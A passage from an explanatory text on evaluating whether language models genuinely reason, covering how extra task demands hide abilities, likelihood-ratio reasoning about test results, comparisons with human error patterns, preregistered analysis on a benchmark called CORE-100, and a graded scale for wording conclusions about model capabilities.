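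Firestone's main example is infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. They may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. But removing an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language than their failure to speak is.

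Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three ways in which a language model can fail despite having an ability:

- The test may demand something extra, such as an unusual answer format.
- The model may have too little room to compute, for instance because it has to answer without writing anything first.
- Another process in the model may interfere. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic had already developed a general method, but memorised answers went on spoiling their results on new questions until further training removed them.

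Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of extra task demands on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested grammar with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They either asked the model which sentence was more correct, which is the more demanding version, or checked whether it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They also used number patterns and trick questions to compare writing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people think of $3.

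Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number patterns, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at several stages of training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions. So when a test requires much besides the ability in question, a small model's failure is particularly weak evidence that it lacks that ability. The models were all from 2024 or earlier and had no training as assistants, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to current chatbots.

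The likelihood ratio can account for such demands. Suppose a confusing format would let even a deliberating system pass only 60% of the pairs, while the shortcut still passes 20%.

| Pairs passed out of five | Deliberation passes 90% | Deliberation passes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,845 to 1 for deliberation | 243 to 1 for deliberation |
| 4 | 51 to 1 for deliberation | 41 to 1 for deliberation |
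| 3 | 1.4 to 1 for deliberation | 6.8 to 1 for deliberation |
| 2 | 25 to 1 for the shortcut | 1.1 to 1 for deliberation |
| 1 | 910 to 1 for the shortcut | 5.3 to 1 for the shortcut |

The format hardly affects the conclusion from four passes, but it changes two passes from strong evidence for the shortcut to almost no evidence. For the same reason, a long calculation needs its own estimate of how often a correct method goes wrong, as the Tower of Hanoi case showed.

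Switching to an easier two-option format makes a pass weaker evidence of reasoning, because a system that guesses is right half the time. If a reasoning system passes 90% of the time and the shortcut's pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, a pass favors reasoning by only 1.8 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1.

It isn't always clear which demands are extra. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without running a program. Millière and Rathkopf consider counting an extra demand. But if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can work out an answer in an unfamiliar alphabet, they might reasonably count a letter's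 position among the intermediate results. The evaluator has to decide which demands are extra before the test, or any failure can be explained away afterwards.

An evaluator who suspects that an extra demand caused a failure should remove the demand and test again. If the failure disappears, the demand was probably responsible. Firestone describes a failure that he thinks extra demands don't explain. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. The networks had learned other relations between shapes, such as whether one enclosed another, and they had only two possible answers. This result is evidence about those networks and that training, and newer systems may well do better.

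### Comparing models with people

Human results help estimate how often a careful solver fails, but people don't always deliberate either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday questions about causes and effects, each with two possible answers. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version, the soup is on the table, so the right answer changes to "colder".

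People got 71% of the questions right, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Many of the models made the same mistakes as people. Most people and models answered correctly when the soup was on the stove, but both often said that soup on the table would get warmer. Irrelevant words also affected the answers. When the drink on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Both groups also did better on questions about whether Chicago is still north of Ali after Ali turns around than on the same questions about a painting.

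In a second group of 70 people, getting a question wrong once multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, so inattention alone doesn't explain the mistakes. But some of the "wrong" answers may reflect a sensible reading of the story. People usually turn on a stove to heat something, so a reader who is told about stew may assume that Ali is about to put it on the stove. Questions about compass directions leave less room for such assumptions.

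Studdiford and Lupyan then studied the open models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. For each question they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as from "north" to "south", and three that changed only an irrelevant object, such as from "painting" to "mountain". They copied each head's activity on the variants into the model's run on the original question to tell whether the head mainly affected the answer through the relation or the object. They then switched off heads of each kind.

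Switching off the object-sensitive heads quickly made the models' answers less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

This is good evidence that the models' humanlike errors depend on processing specific content, and the result held when the researchers combined 15 models. It is weaker evidence about how the models reach correct answers, because the main measure was how closely they matched people, including people's mistakes. The object-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may have disturbed more of the later processing than switching off other heads. The best models matched people less closely because they avoided many human errors,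 and the researchers didn't examine those models' internal activity. The evidence about people is indirect, since two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

An evaluator can't assume that human scores come from deliberation. If most people say that the stew gets warmer, a model that gives the same answer matches the typical human response, but the match doesn't show that either the people or the model worked out where the stew was.

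Human scores also depend on who takes the test and how. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving ARC puzzles, notes that its averages come from online workers paid at a particular rate and could change with other incentives or more time pressure. The conditions for people and models have to match too. In a comparison Millière and Rathkopf describe, people outperformed models on complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

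Researchers can also match conditions by giving people the models' restrictions. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. Firestone and a colleague showed people such patterns and had them choose from labels the networks could use. People agreed with the networks more often than chance, so part of the strange behaviour came from being forced to choose a label.

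### Does the mechanism matter?

Even with matched tests, researchers disagree about whether it is worth finding out how a model gets its answers. Bubeck defended his focus on results, telling Quanta Magazine that the aim is to solve problems that matter and speed up research. Mitchell accepts this for some uses, such as AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. It relies on statistical associations that nobody fully understands but that seem to work. She is concerned about answers that nobody can easily check.

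Kambhampati gives another reason for this concern. Developers can check mathematics and code automatically, so they can easily train models on which answers are right. He thinks reasoning models have absorbed many examples of good solutions in those fields but have not necessarily learned a general way to reason. If he is right, a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that its legal or medical advice will be reliable. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call this reasoning.

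*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that imitating reasoning can be a form of reasoning. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, which they say can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model writes steps like those of a person thinking aloud, reads them back, corrects some of its errors and reaches results it could not have reached at once. Children also learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults often use methods whose principles they don't understand. Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense, a misleading prompt can easily throw them off, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

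Their argument fits the definition of deliberation used here when the model uses what it writes, as a person does when adding by following Levesque's Book B. It is weaker when the steps only look like reasoning, as with the maze models that did just as well with logs from the wrong maze.

People can also make the opposite mistake of accepting only humanlike methods, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a general method for addition shows competence even if no person adds that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by an unfamiliar method that still uses intermediate results. Beger and colleagues likewise don't call a rule wrong just because the puzzle's designers didn't intend it, but they object to treating a high score as proof that a model has found the intended idea.

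How much it matters whether the answers come from reasoning or a shortcut depends mainly on whether someone will check them and whether the new cases will resemble those in the test.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Someone who already knows that a model passed four of five pairs can choose pass rates that make almost any conclusion look strong. If the inspector lowered the shortcut's assumed pass rate from 20% to 5%, the same result would favour deliberation by about 11,000 to 1 instead of 51 to 1. The evaluator should therefore write down the shortcut, the expected pass rates, the questions, the scoring rules and the number of attempts before running the model.

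Li and colleagues did this for CORE-100. They registered their analysis in advance and stored digital fingerprints of the code and the questions. One set of planned tests compared each model's score on the Active questions with its balanced accuracy, and the other checked whether three prompts improved four models. They labelled everything else exploratory, including the finding that models mostly overlook constraints that require an object to be somewhere. They dropped Grok 4.2 because its provider was too slow, under a rule they had set beforehand. They also recorded their later change to the naturalness threshold.

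The plan also limited false alarms. Testing three prompts on four models makes 12 comparisons. If no prompt had any effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Li and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. It multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the prompt did nothing) by 12. The one reliable gain, DeepSeek R1's, had an adjusted p-value of 0.038, below the usual limit of 0.05.

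An evaluator can still follow up on surprises, but should test them on new questions. For example, if a model fails whenever a form mentions a vocational college, the evaluator can propose that the model is using a new shortcut, but needs to test that on forms other than the ones that suggested it.

### A scale of claims

The wording of a conclusion should match the kind of evidence behind it. "The model reasons" could mean any of the following.

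| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It answers correctly on this test | Its score, with the prompt, date and number of attempts | Whether a simple rule would score as well |
| It does better than a named rule could | The rule's score on the same questions | Whether it uses a different shortcut |
| It tracks the constraint | Pairs in which the constraint is present or absent, with both error rates, and edits that should change nothing | How it does this, and whether it uses a richer cue |
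| It uses its written steps | A changed value in the text that leads to the matching answer | Whether it does so on other problems |
| It computes and uses this intermediate result | A change to that value inside the model or its text that leads to the matching answer, with controls | Whether it does so beyond the cases tested |

Li and colleagues make only the claim about tracking. Even their phrase "right for the wrong reason" means only that a model answers correctly when the constraint applies but not when it is removed.

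A claim about mechanism doesn't necessarily include the claims above it in the table. The experiment that replaced Texas with California showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku could use the state to complete one sentence, but not how often the model gets such questions right. A test of a thousand capitals would measure accuracy but could leave the mechanism unknown. Evidence from inside a model tends to cover few questions, so the conclusion has to list them.

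Claims about what a model *can* do also go beyond a single test. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". A lucky success or a memorised answer is not enough. Claims that a model *cannot* do something need just as much care. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models understand that someone can hold a false belief. A model without assistant training couldn't answer in the required format, but the probabilities it gave to the possible answers could still show the relevant ability. Until the evaluator has tried a simpler format, more room to write and a few examples, the fair wording is that the model failed this test under these conditions.

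On CORE-100, for example, "GPT-5.4 can reason about hidden constraints" and "GPT-5.4 only matches patterns" both go beyond the evidence. A better conclusion would be: "When choosing between two options in July 2026, GPT-5.4 acted on 92% of the hidden constraints that applied and 31% of those that had been removed. It did worst when an object had to be at the destination." Someone planning deliveries with the model can tell from this which mistakes to look for.
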